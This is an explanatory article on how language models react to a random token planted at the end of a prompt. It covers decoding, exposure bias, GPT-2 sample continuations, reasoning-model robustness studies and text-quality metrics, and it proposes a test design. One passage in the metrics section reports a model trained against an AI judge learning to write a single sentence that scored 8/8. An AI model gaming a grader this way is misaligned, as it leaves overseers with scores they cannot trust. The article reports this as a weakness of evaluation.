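# What a random token at the end of a prompt does to a language model's text

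## How does a language model continue a prompt, and what counts as a perturbed one?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a piece of text. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a byte. To generate text, a program uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. In a random-token test, a researcher adds a randomly drawn token to the end of an ordinary prompt and examines the continuation, which is the text the model generates next. Some continuations fit the random token into a sensible sentence. Others change the subject, become incoherent, or repeat one phrase. Models also occasionally generate unsuitable tokens in normal use, and the test reproduces this error at a point the researcher chooses.

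### From tokens to text

Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits any text into tokens from that vocabulary and passes their index numbers to the network. Most common English words are single tokens, which often include the space before the word. Other languages need more tokens per word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the German word *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three tokens.

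The prefix is all the tokens before the one the model has to predict, whether they come from the prompt or from the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate prediction with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four tokens. The network gives each token a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probabilities, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, form the next-token distribution.

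Suppose the program picks *all*. The prefix is now "So long and thanks for all", and the network computes a new distribution, in which *the* has the highest probability, 0.77. The cycle repeats until the model generates a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The network processes a token the same way whether a researcher planted it, the user typed it or the model generated it, and a standard generator has no step for removing a token. A single bad token can therefore affect every later prediction, as long as it stays within the text that the network can process.

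There are several ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here *all*. The same prompt then yields the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often quite repetitive. Sampling at temperature 1 draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities as they stand, so *all* comes up in 44 draws out of 100 on average and *that* in 8. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between the scores and favours the leading tokens, while a value above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution:

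| Token | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A full vocabulary contains many thousands of unsuitable tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is large enough that sampling at temperature 1 draws one from time to time. Jurafsky and Martin blame these draws for the weird sentences that plain sampling produces. Truncation sampling gives the less probable tokens zero probability before the draw. Without truncation, sampling resembles a mild random-token test. It is milder than adding a token chosen without regard to the prefix, because even an improbable draw follows the model's own distribution, which depends on the prefix.

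The decoding method also affects how much one can conclude from a result. Greedy decoding gives a perturbed prompt exactly one continuation, but sampling can give a different one on every run, so a single terrible continuation may be due to chance.

### Training on real prefixes

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the true next token becomes more probable. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. Maximum-likelihood training makes that product as large as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, the sum of the negative logarithms, which amounts to the same thing. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ:

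loss = −log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines the loss this way, as an average over real texts and their prompts. With natural logarithms, a true next token that the model gave probability 0.44 adds 0.82 to the sum. One given probability 0.08 adds 2.53, and one given probability 0.001 adds 6.91.

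During this training, the model predicts each token from the preceding words of the training text, even when its own predictions were different. Say the text reads "So long and thanks for all the fish", and after *for* the model gives its highest probability to *your* and a low probability to *all*. The low probability of *all* raises the loss, but the next prediction still starts from the true words "So long and thanks for all". This practice is called teacher forcing. During generation, the prefix fills up with the model's own tokens instead, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. Web pages contain typos and broken markup, so the model is trained on some flawed prefixes, but a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary rarely looks like a mistake a person would make.

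Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the n-th root of the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the text, where n is the number of tokens. The root makes long and short texts comparable. For example, if a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a random token with a probability of 1/65,536 replaces the last one, the perplexity of the four tokens rises to about 45.

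The notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* show that a model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, while a model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. The main transformer that He and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles reached 27.81 on articles outside its training data, and their LSTM, an older type of network, reached 34.80. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity is very sensitive to the tokenizer, since n counts tokens and two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of them.

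### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model. The assistants most people use are post-trained models, which have gone through further stages of training. Jurafsky and Martin list three. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to a large collection of instructions. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses where a person or another model has chosen one over the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward for solving mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers.

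An early GPT model shows what these stages add. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, because the prompt could well come from a list of similar exercises, but it is useless as an answer.

Post-training could change the outcome of a random-token test for at least two reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards or penalises text the model generated, so a post-trained model, unlike a pure base model, has had some training on its own prefixes, including those that contain mistakes. Second, chat software wraps the user's message in special markers and usually adds one that opens the assistant's turn, so a stray token at the end of the message is no longer the last token of the prefix.

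Most of the experiments used small, old base models. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) ran their random-token test on versions of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that had been trained further on web text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). He and colleagues trained their own models from scratch. The largest models now have trillions of parameters. Small base models are useful for studying what maximum-likelihood training does by itself, since they have had no other training, but they are weak evidence about how an assistant of 2026 would behave.

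### Perturbed prompts

A perturbed prompt is one that somebody has altered, on purpose or by accident, so that it no longer resembles the prefixes in the training text. An invented prompt shows the main alterations side by side:

| Alteration | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | The ferry to the island leaves every morning at |
| Random token at the end | The ferry to the island leaves every morning at copper |
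| Some tokens replaced | The ferry lemon the island leaves every seven at |
| Words shuffled | island at leaves The morning to every the ferry |
| Wholly random | copper unless 41 scarf of violin hence Tuesday wrote |
| Cut inside a token | The ferry to the island leaves every morni |

Cundy and Ermon replaced the last token of each prompt with one drawn at random from their dataset. Common tokens come up often in such a draw, whereas a uniform draw from the vocabulary is as likely to pick a rare name or a meaningless fragment as *the*. The uniform draw is therefore probably the harsher test. An off-distribution prefix is one that real text would almost never contain. A random final token usually creates one, but sometimes the token fits the words before it. In one of Cundy and Ermon's prompts, a news report about a judge named Clements, the text before the random token ended in "Clements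 disagreed" and the token was "particula", which could be the beginning of *particularly*.

He and colleagues damaged much more of the prompt. In one experiment they replaced a fixed share of the tokens, such as 10 or 30 percent, with tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. In another they shuffled the words of real Wikipedia passages, and in the most extreme case they filled the whole prefix with random words. One such 120-token prefix ended in "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person". For comparison, they had the model continue intact passages and text it had generated itself. After one random final token, the rest of the prompt still establishes a subject and a style. Shuffling destroys the grammar but keeps the vocabulary of the subject. A wholly random prefix has no subject to return to, so the continuation can at most return to normal sentences.

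A prompt cut off inside a token differs from the other perturbed prompts because it involves no randomness and every character in it is correct. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is *g*, but a small Llama 3.2 model gave it a probability of only 0.002. The tokenizer encodes *processing* as a single token but splits *processin* into *process* and *in*, so that pair was almost never followed by a *g* in training. "Hello wor", the example in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), has the same problem. A user can create such a prompt by pausing in the middle of a word.

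### How a continuation goes wrong

Arora and colleagues name repetition and incoherence among the faults of generated text, and both are usually called degeneration. The examples here continue the ferry prompt that ends in *copper*. A loop repeats the same token or phrase without end, as in "and copper and copper and copper and copper and copper". An incoherent continuation does not form sentences, as in "the of harbour seldom were ticket until blue". Topic drift is a different fault, because the text stays fluent but leaves the prompt's subject, in this case the ferry, as in "prices rose again on Tuesday, and analysts expect mining shares to follow".

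A continuation can have more than one of these faults, such as drifting for a few paragraphs and then looping. It can also have none, as when the model continues with "-coloured dawn, before the wind gets up", which makes the random token part of an ordinary sentence about a ferry.

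## What happened when a random token was put at the end of a prompt?

In an appendix to the first version of their paper, from June 2023, Cundy and Ermon printed one model's continuations of five prompts that ended in a random token, along with its continuations of the same passages without that token. The model was GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, which could process 1,024 tokens at a time. They had fine-tuned it (trained it further) by maximum likelihood on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data.

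Each prompt was the opening of a web page, around 200 words long, with its last token replaced by a random one. The program then sampled at temperature 1, choosing at each step from only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95 percent. This excludes most of the very unlikely tokens that plain sampling would produce, so the random token was probably the strangest one in the text, at least at first.

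### The five continuations

One prompt came from an article about a management reshuffle at Toyota. It announced a full list of changes and ended at the heading "Changes to executives' areas of responsibility", followed by the random token *John*. The model continued with "Schmitt, Managing Director of Toyota" and nine more executives, apparently all invented, including one from the "Nippon Professional Grooming Club". It then wrote a muddled but readable piece about plug-in hybrids, in which the physicist Michio Kaku is president of Toyota. After about 250 words, it wrote the credit "Source: Google+" twice, then repeated "Source: Quora" until the text ended.

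This is the only full loop among the model's samples, and it is hard to attribute to the random token. The text was due to list executives at that point, and *John* is a plausible start to such a list, so the prefix was hardly off-distribution. The loop also began much later, where a web page would credit its sources and stop. The failure is still striking because Cundy and Ermon associate degeneration particularly with low temperatures and small models, and this text was sampled at temperature 1. For the same few tokens to come up every time, the model must have given them nearly all of the probability.

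In a Seattle news report, immigrant business owners close for a day in protest, while one bar owner stays open and plans to give part of his takings to a charity for immigrants. The original passage reads "And he's calling on other". With *finalists* in place of *other*, the model continued "in the project to pay back what he's paid on every purchase". The sentence is grammatical, but no project or finalists appear in the report. A few lines later in the model's text, the owner, who moved from Mexico in 1984, says the country needs no more "illegals". A judge then wants school officials to remove a sign, a "Korea-based Senator" comments, and an appeal to download an app appears near the end.

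The prompt about a failed North Korean missile launch ended with "covert operations" and the fragment *scen*. The model completed the word as *scenically*, closed the quotation and kept writing about North Korea to the end. Most of its sentences are coherent, but the facts are wrong. For example, the model wrote that most of Pyongyang's elite "are U.S. intelligence" and that a man who died in 1994 has been tweeting.

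In the court report, where the judge is named Clements, the random token was the fragment *agos*. The continuation doesn't use the fragment and starts a new sentence. The text then introduces people and events that are not in the prompt. The judge has found two other people guilty of helping to incite hatred, and the Supreme Court of Canada has a member who is a "former face of hate speech". The convicted man gets nine months in prison, as he did in the prompt, but also $500,000 "for fighting the charges".

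The worst of the five continues a blog post about a new doughnut sundae at a Disney park, but drifts off topic and ends up incoherent. It moves from peanut butter cups and Oreos to the words "Anyway, we digress", then to "code-changing", a firm called "YAMAHA Haircutters", pixel art and an exhibition at the Smithsonian. Towards the end, the label "Colourful Imagery" recurs in square brackets, and one series of pictures "uses heart modeled Granny Smith cruelly, deformed words".

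In the other four texts, the model moved on from the random token almost at once. It made *John*, *finalists* and *scen* part of a phrase and continued without using *agos*. The texts went wrong later, in ways that did not obviously depend on how odd the token was. The texts that followed the two meaningless fragments, *scen* and *agos*, keep to their subject, though badly, and the loop came after the token that fitted best.

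### The same passages left alone

All this would be better evidence against the random token if the model had written well without it. Mostly it had not.

When the Toyota passage is continued without *John*, the text does not loop, but it names "Jeff Gunderson" as Toyota's new chief executive, although the prompt names Akio Toyoda as chief executive. It then includes a speech by a president called "Gene Munster", which turns into something like an interview, with answers from a "Mugster" and views on electric vehicles from a "CEO Musk". The ice-cream post also drifts, starting sensibly with vanilla ice cream and how to order the sundae, then placing the dining room in Chicago and moving on to a contest for comic-book artists.

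The court report here is also full of invented names. The defendant's lawyer says that his client's lawyer wants more evidence, the text mentions a "badity order", and College Park, where the prompt sets the courtroom, becomes a city with two universities. It would be difficult to tell from the two court texts alone which one had followed a random token.

The North Korea comparison has a different problem. The supposedly clean prompt contains two stray words, *Kham* before "secret operation" and *rotten* after the number 13, that aren't in the prompt ending in *scen*. They are probably left over from the random tokens that Cundy and Ermon insert into texts to train their own method. The continuation has a few garbled quotations, then turns into copyright notices, keywords and website menus. So this pair compares one random token at the end with two in the middle, and is little help in judging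 the effect of having none.

In the remaining example, the Seattle prompt, the two continuations differ greatly. This pair is better evidence than the Quora loop that one token can matter. The model continued "he's calling on other" with "business owners to do the same". Two customers then praise the owner, a reporter drives around and finds a few closed shops, and the owner explains why he stayed open. The text finishes with an end token, as a news item should. When *finalists* replaced *other*, the same model wrote the text with the judge, the senator and the app.

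### How far ten texts can go

Cundy and Ermon printed only one continuation per prompt, even for the Seattle pair. At temperature 1, a second run might have gone wrong after "calling on other" or gone well after "calling on finalists". They also did not score the damage, so we can't estimate from these samples how often either happens.

The loop is weak evidence that the random token had an effect. If the token made no difference and one of the ten texts was going to loop anyway, that text would have been among the five perturbed ones half the time. The absence of loops in the other five is also weak evidence, because a model that looped on 45 percent of ordinary prompts would still produce no loops in five of them about one time in twenty.

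The model also wrote poorly even on intact prompts. It scored 0.51 on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text. Llama-2-7b, the larger model in the later version of the paper, scored 0.85 after the same kind of training, though under somewhat different test conditions. The smaller model drifted and made things up so much on intact prompts that five samples could reveal the harm from a random token only if it was large.

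Comparisons between training methods are even less reliable, because the random tokens differ from model to model. The same court report ended in *agos* for this model and in *particula* for another, a fragment that is much easier to work into a sentence.

Cundy and Ermon claim only that the model "has a tendency to degenerate after a random token". The samples are consistent with that, but also with a tendency to degenerate after any token. They show only that a small base model can work a random token into a sentence within a word or two, and that the text can still end in a loop a few hundred words later.

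The later version of the paper includes perturbed samples from a bigger network, Llama-2-7b, but only after training with SequenceMatch, which lets the model delete the previous token. It includes none from the same network after plain maximum-likelihood training, so it does not settle the question for a bigger network. In one sample, the random token happened to fit: a report on the 2016 primaries broke off at "A recount is not automatic, operations", and the model continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said".

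### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of this test on a model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-2 was already four years old when Cundy and Ermon used it, so their samples are evidence about an old model. The newer evidence comes from experiments that only partly resemble theirs.

In the closest parallel, the random tokens appeared by accident. ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, post-trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. Sampling occasionally produced a token unrelated to the surrounding text, such as a character from an unrelated script or a vocabulary entry reserved for future use. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists seven cases, all from reasoning about parentheses. In one, the model wrote "Then outer parentheses", then a Chinese character, then "might not be needed". The developers write that the text after such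 a token "seems to mostly ignore it". The strange tokens were unlucky draws, since the most probable token at these points was a sensible one, most often *the*.

These examples overstate how much better the newer model does than GPT-2. The developers define these episodes as brief and recoverable, and count loops and lasting breakdowns as separate faults, so their examples were bound to be recoveries. They also stopped the runs around the strange token, and the report shows only a dozen or so tokens after each one. The Toyota text also looked fine at that point. The developers don't regard the episodes as harmless. If a chain of thought containing a stray token reaches the right answer, reinforcement learning rewards the stray token along with the rest, which may make stray tokens more common. In the most degraded test version of the model, their detector flagged 19.9 percent of responses.

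In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how nine reasoning models with publicly available weights handled deliberate and much heavier damage. They chose mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models had solved, and cut off each model's own working partway through. In one condition, they scattered random characters through the last step until it was one-third random characters. In another, they replaced the step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then completed the working eight times. For most models and most kinds of damage, at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer on nearly every problem. After a paragraph about slavery in the United States, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to its problem about a two-digit number.

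The models wrote extra text to recover. QwQ-32B, one of the largest models in the test, wrote 6 percent more than in its original working after the random characters and 167 percent more after the Wikipedia paragraph. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 111 and 665 percent more. Judging only the final answer is also lenient, since a model that rambles for a page and then gets the number right counts as a full success. A mathematics problem also gives the model something definite to return to, unlike the opening of a news article.

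A single token can still lead a newer model to a wrong answer, even when the token does not look out of place. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) examines tokens that models sampled themselves while solving mathematics problems and that were followed by a drop in their chance of success. The researchers took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, kept or deleted the first such token, and had the model generate the rest again. With the token deleted, Llama-3.1-8B was right on its first new attempt 60 percent of the time in one setting. With the token kept, about a third of the solutions in one setting never reached the right answer in 64 attempts.

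The researchers picked these tokens because a drop follows them, so deleting them should bring some benefit by definition. It is harder to explain 64 failures in a row this way. These tokens are nothing like *agos*, though. In a worked example from the paper, the calculation error is in a different part of the solution from the cliff tokens.

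## How can the damage be measured?

Researchers can score a mathematics solution by its final answer, but the continuation of a news report has no right answer, so they measure its repetition, predictability, resemblance to human text and coherence separately. Each measure gives a good score to some kinds of bad text.

### Repetition

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The measure rep-n is the percentage of a text's n-grams that repeat an earlier one, and diversity combines the results for n from 2 to 4:

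rep-n = 100 × (1 − number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams)

diversity = (1 − rep-2/100) × (1 − rep-3/100) × (1 − rep-4/100)

A text in which no pair of neighbouring words occurs twice has a diversity of 1. A loop like the one in the Toyota text, with "Source: Quora" repeated 15 times, is at the other extreme. Its 30 words form 29 pairs of neighbouring words but only two different ones, "Source: Quora" and "Quora Source:".

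| n | Total n-grams | Different n-grams | rep-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 2 | 93.1 |
| 3 | 28 | 2 | 92.9 |
| 4 | 27 | 2 | 92.6 |

The diversity is 2/29 × 2/28 × 2/27, or about 0.0004.

A loop lowers the score much less if the score covers the whole text. If the same loop follows 250 words with no repeated pair of words, the diversity of all 280 words is 0.74. The model's texts in Cundy and Ermon's test had a diversity of 0.55, which could come from mild repetition throughout or from loops in some of the texts. A longer text is also more likely to reuse phrases such as "of the", so only texts of similar length are comparable.

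Diversity depends on the number of different n-grams, not on how the repeats are spread among them. For example, a 30-word text could be a sentence of 15 different words written twice, or a single word written 16 times and followed by 14 new words. Both texts have 29 pairs, 15 of them different, so rep-2 is 48.3 for both. A related measure, n-gram entropy, falls when a few n-grams dominate. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each n-gram's share of the total. For pairs, it is 3.9 bits for the repeated sentence and 2.8 bits for the repeated word.

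Neither measure can detect incoherence. The string "the of harbour seldom were ticket until blue" repeats nothing and has a perfect diversity of 1.

### Perplexity

Developers usually compute perplexity on real text, where every prediction follows a real prefix, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts after a wrong token. Two models could give the same probabilities after every prefix in the test text, and therefore have the same perplexity, but behave differently after a random token. Given "The ferry to the island leaves every morning at copper", one might return to the ferry while the other gets stuck repeating itself.

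Real models can also differ far more in their generated text than in their perplexity. When Cundy and Ermon compared ordinary training with SequenceMatch, the perplexities were 4.51 and 4.69, but the MAUVE scores, which measure resemblance to human text, were 0.51 and 0.97. Perplexity on real text can still help rank models by how useful their text is for training other models. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial training text without exposing private data, cites a 2023 finding that it does this about as well as MAUVE.

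Researchers can also compute the perplexity of the generated text under a scoring model. A very high value indicates gibberish. A low value may mean fluent prose, but it may also mean a loop, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. If the scoring model gives every token in a loop a probability of 0.98, the perplexity is 1.02, close to the minimum of 1.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested this by damaging human-written text and checking whether the scores got worse. They took Wikipedia passages of about 250 tokens and added copies of each passage's last four tokens to the end. With GPT-2 large as the scoring model, the perplexity fell from 21.8 to 15.5 after 10 copies and to 8.1 after 30, so the most repetitive text got the best score. They also made sequences by picking at random from the ten most common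 four-token phrases in the data, such as "in the middle of" and "the top of the". These sequences had a perplexity of 4.5, against 25.6 for human passages. Repetition measures did detect them, since 54 percent of their 4-grams were repeats, against 2 percent in the human text.

A perplexity close to that of human text is a safer target than the lowest perplexity, but an average can still mislead. If half of a text is a loop with a perplexity of 1.02 and the other half is gibberish with a perplexity of 600, the overall perplexity is about 25, almost the same as that of the human passages.

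The score also depends on which model does the scoring. In a study by He and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes generated text, and the original models scored it. GPT-2 small gave 21.1 to the text from its own fine-tuned version and 24.4 to the text from each of the two larger models (lower is better). OPT-2.7b, a model from a different developer, ranked the largest model's text best and the smallest's worst. A random-token test should therefore use a scoring model unrelated to the model that wrote the text.

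### Resemblance to human text

MAUVE compares a large set of generated texts with a large set of human-written ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) introduced it in a paper also called *MAUVE*. The calculation has four steps.

1. A neural network, by default GPT-2 large, turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar features tend to have similar embeddings.
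2. An algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings into clusters. The share of human texts in each cluster gives a distribution P, and the share of generated texts gives a distribution Q.
3. The program mixes the two distributions into R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and computes how far P and Q each are from R. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. It converts each divergence into a number between 0 and 1, exp(−c × KL), where c is normally 5. These two numbers are the coordinates of a point, and varying λ traces out the divergence curve.
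4. The MAUVE score is the area under that curve. It is 1 if P and Q are identical and approaches 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

Suppose there are only two clusters, with the human texts split evenly between them and 90 percent of the generated texts in the first. With λ at one half, R has 70 percent in the first cluster and 30 percent in the second. The divergences from R are 0.087 for the human texts and 0.116 for the generated ones, which give a point on the curve with coordinates 0.65 and 0.56. The area under the whole curve is about 0.67.

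KL(Q‖R) is large when the model produces a kind of text that people rarely write, such as loops, while KL(P‖R) is large when the model rarely produces a kind of text that people do write.

Pillutla and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand texts on each side and used 5,000 themselves. With fewer, the score tends to be too high and varies more between runs. Cundy and Ermon used 512, so their 0.51 for the maximum-likelihood model is probably too high. The score also depends on the settings, so Pillutla and colleagues advise using it only to compare models under identical settings. The scores of GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7b therefore don't reliably measure the gap between those two models.

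The embedding network can change the result completely. He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens in each of 1,000 human passages with random tokens and compared the passages with 1,000 undamaged ones:

| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 large | MAUVE with RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

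MAUVE takes the embedding from the last token of the text, and GPT-2 mostly uses nearby tokens to compute it. In a random-token test, a model that writes nonsense for a sentence and then recovers would therefore get a nearly perfect score. RoBERTa's score, by contrast, fell to almost nothing even though about 96 percent of each passage was intact. If the planted token stays in the scored text, the score may therefore reflect that token instead of the model's response to it. The simplest remedy is to remove the planted token before scoring.

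Some networks also read only the beginning of a text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a paper on generating artificial biomedical text, lists five common embedding models that by default cut texts off after 75 to 256 tokens. The Toyota loop began after about 250 words, which is probably past the cutoff for all five. *ACTG-ARL* also found that weaker embedding models and fewer clusters can raise the score of the same text.

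MAUVE is only partly sensitive to coherence. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that its clusters respond to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. However, when He and colleagues swapped sentences within passages, leaving the last one in place, the MAUVE score did not reliably fall when computed with GPT-2 or RoBERTa. It did fall when computed with ELECTRA, a network trained to spot replaced tokens, and this version also agreed best with human ratings.

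Even with a perfect embedding, the score could miss topic drift if the texts consist only of continuations. Swapping all the continuations between prompts, so that the ferry prompt gets the doughnut text, would leave the score unchanged. Measuring topic drift requires evaluating each prompt and its continuation together.

### Coherence and subject

One measure embeds the prompt and the continuation separately and computes their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

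A single similarity score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The real continuation of the same passage shows how high the score normally is, since human writers also change the subject, and a continuation of an unrelated passage shows what a low score looks like. The measure also does not assess truth or grammar. The North Korea text would probably score well despite its false claims, and so would an endless repetition of "the ferry to the island".

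People can judge all of this at once. In the human ratings used to test MAUVE, each rater saw a prompt with two continuations and chose, on a five-point scale, which was more human-like, more interesting or more sensible. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a ranking by giving each system a strength s and estimating the probability that A beats B as s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). For a random-token test, it would be better to show raters the prompt without the planted token, because raters who saw a stray *finalists* would know which condition they were judging.

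Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead, but this can fail badly. In an early example from He and colleagues, UniEval, a judge built on the T5 model, gave human-written summaries an average score of 0.864. It gave 0.905 to a "summary" made up of just two sentences that described it as coherent, consistent and relevant.

A newer judge had a similar weakness. In *ACTG-ARL*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite checked artificial abstracts against eight requirements, such as the right research area and the right organism. A model trained to raise this score learned to write a single short sentence that mentioned everything, and the judge gave it 8 out of 8. Judges are probably more reliable in a random-token test, because a random token doesn't train the model to exploit their weaknesses. But the case shows that a bad text can pass every item on a checklist.

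Judges are also inconsistent, both with themselves and with each other. When *ACTG-ARL* had Gemini label the same abstracts twice, 84 percent of the labels matched. Gemini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct matched on 69 percent. The labels had about 13 options each and some were ambiguous, so perfect agreement was unlikely. The labels described the abstracts' content rather than the quality of their prose, so the figures give only a rough idea of how consistent a judge of damaged continuations would be. Testers would need to check such a judge against human ratings on a sample of their own texts.

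The ferry examples show why a test needs several measures. These are the results one would expect, not measured ones:

| Continuation | Diversity | Perplexity under another model | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop: "and copper and copper…" | Near 0 | Very low | Low, but high if the loop repeats *ferry* |
| Incoherent: "the of harbour seldom…" | Near 1 | Very high | Uncertain, since *harbour* and *ticket* fit the subject |
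| Topic drift: copper prices | Normal | Normal | Low |
| Absorbed: "-coloured dawn…" | Normal | Normal | Normal |

### A controlled random-token test

The design below is a proposal, not an established standard. It responds to weaknesses in the existing tests, especially the use of only five prompts, with one random token and one sample for each.

The test would use several hundred prompts, about ten random tokens for each prompt and several samples for each combination. For example, 500 prompts, ten tokens and four samples would give 20,000 perturbed continuations. Comparing tokens shows whether the damage depends on the token, and repeating samples shows how much the results vary by chance. If 5 percent of 1,000 independent continuations loop, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. But continuations of the same prompt are not independent, so adding prompts improves the estimate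 more than adding samples, and the margin should be calculated from the variation between prompts. MAUVE would need a separate run with about 5,000 prompts because it requires thousands of different human texts for comparison.

Every model in a comparison should get the same prompts and the same random tokens, as far as their tokenizers allow. Testers should also record the probability each model gave the random token, so they can separate tokens that happened to fit, like *John*, from strange ones.

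Two controls are necessary. In the first, the model continues the original prompt, sampled as many times as the perturbed one. Otherwise, the model's ordinary faults could be mistaken for damage from the token. In the second, the planted token is plausible but wrong, such as *noon* after "The ferry to the island leaves every morning at", which fits the grammar but is not in the morning. If *noon* does as much damage as a random token like *copper*, the damage probably comes from any change to the original text rather than from how strange the token is.

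Testers should score short stretches at increasing distances from the planted token, such as tokens 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, and compare each with the same stretch of the control texts. Averaging over the whole text can hide a brief early disruption and make a late loop look mild. Comparing the stretches also shows whether the damage fades or grows. To measure this, researchers have developed scores that add up errors over a text and ratios between results on different prefixes. Some continuations will end early with an end token. Testers should count these separately, because the scores for later stretches cover only the texts that reach them.

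Fluency and topic need separate scores. If the prompt is about a ferry, a combined score could rate a fluent article about copper prices and a clumsy one about the ferry as equally damaged. Diversity and perplexity under an unrelated model would catch most fluency problems, and similarity to the prompt would catch changes of topic. Human or model judges should check a sample for both, without knowing which condition each text came from. Testers would also have to report the decoding settings and test base and post-trained models separately.

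## Why does maximum-likelihood training allow one wrong token to spoil the rest?

Maximum-likelihood training uses only prefixes from real text, so it doesn't penalize bad predictions after a prefix that real text never contains, such as one that ends in a random token. Whether the model returns to normal text after such a prefix depends on what it learned from other prefixes.

### What the loss leaves open

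Let P be the distribution of real texts and M the distribution of the texts that the model generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, the same distance that MAUVE uses, is

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(text) log P(text) − Σ P(text) log M(text)

where both sums run over all possible texts. Training cannot change the first sum, because the model does not appear in it. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the training loss averaged over real texts. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence. Nobody knows P itself, but the training texts are a sample from it, and a sample is enough to estimate the loss.

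The chain rule splits the divergence into one term for every prefix:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(prefix) × KL(P(next token | prefix) ‖ M(next token | prefix))

P(prefix) is the probability that a real text begins with that prefix, so common prefixes get more weight. Suppose one text in 100 begins with a certain prefix, and the model's predictions after it diverge from the real distribution by 0.2 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms). That prefix adds 0.002 to the total. A misspelt version that begins one text in 100,000 adds only 0.00003, even with a divergence of 3 nats. If no real text begins "The ferry to the island leaves every morning at copper", that prefix adds nothing, however bad the predictions after it are.

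Cundy and Ermon conclude that a model's behaviour off-distribution is "essentially undetermined", and that nothing in the objective trains the model to recover. This is true of the loss but too strong a claim about a trained network. The same weights produce the predictions after every prefix, so training on the flawed prefixes in web text also affects what the model does after *copper*. The model has to generalise in ordinary use too, because almost any prefix of a few dozen words is new to it, but a random token makes generalising harder.

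### Is the objective biased?

He et al. object to the implication, in the term "exposure bias", that the training objective itself is at fault. The divergence that training minimizes compares whole texts, including those the model generates from its own prefixes, and it is zero only if the model's distribution is identical to that of real text. A model with a perfect fit would generate every prefix exactly as often as real text contains it. Training and generation would then match, so exposure bias can only come from an imperfect fit.

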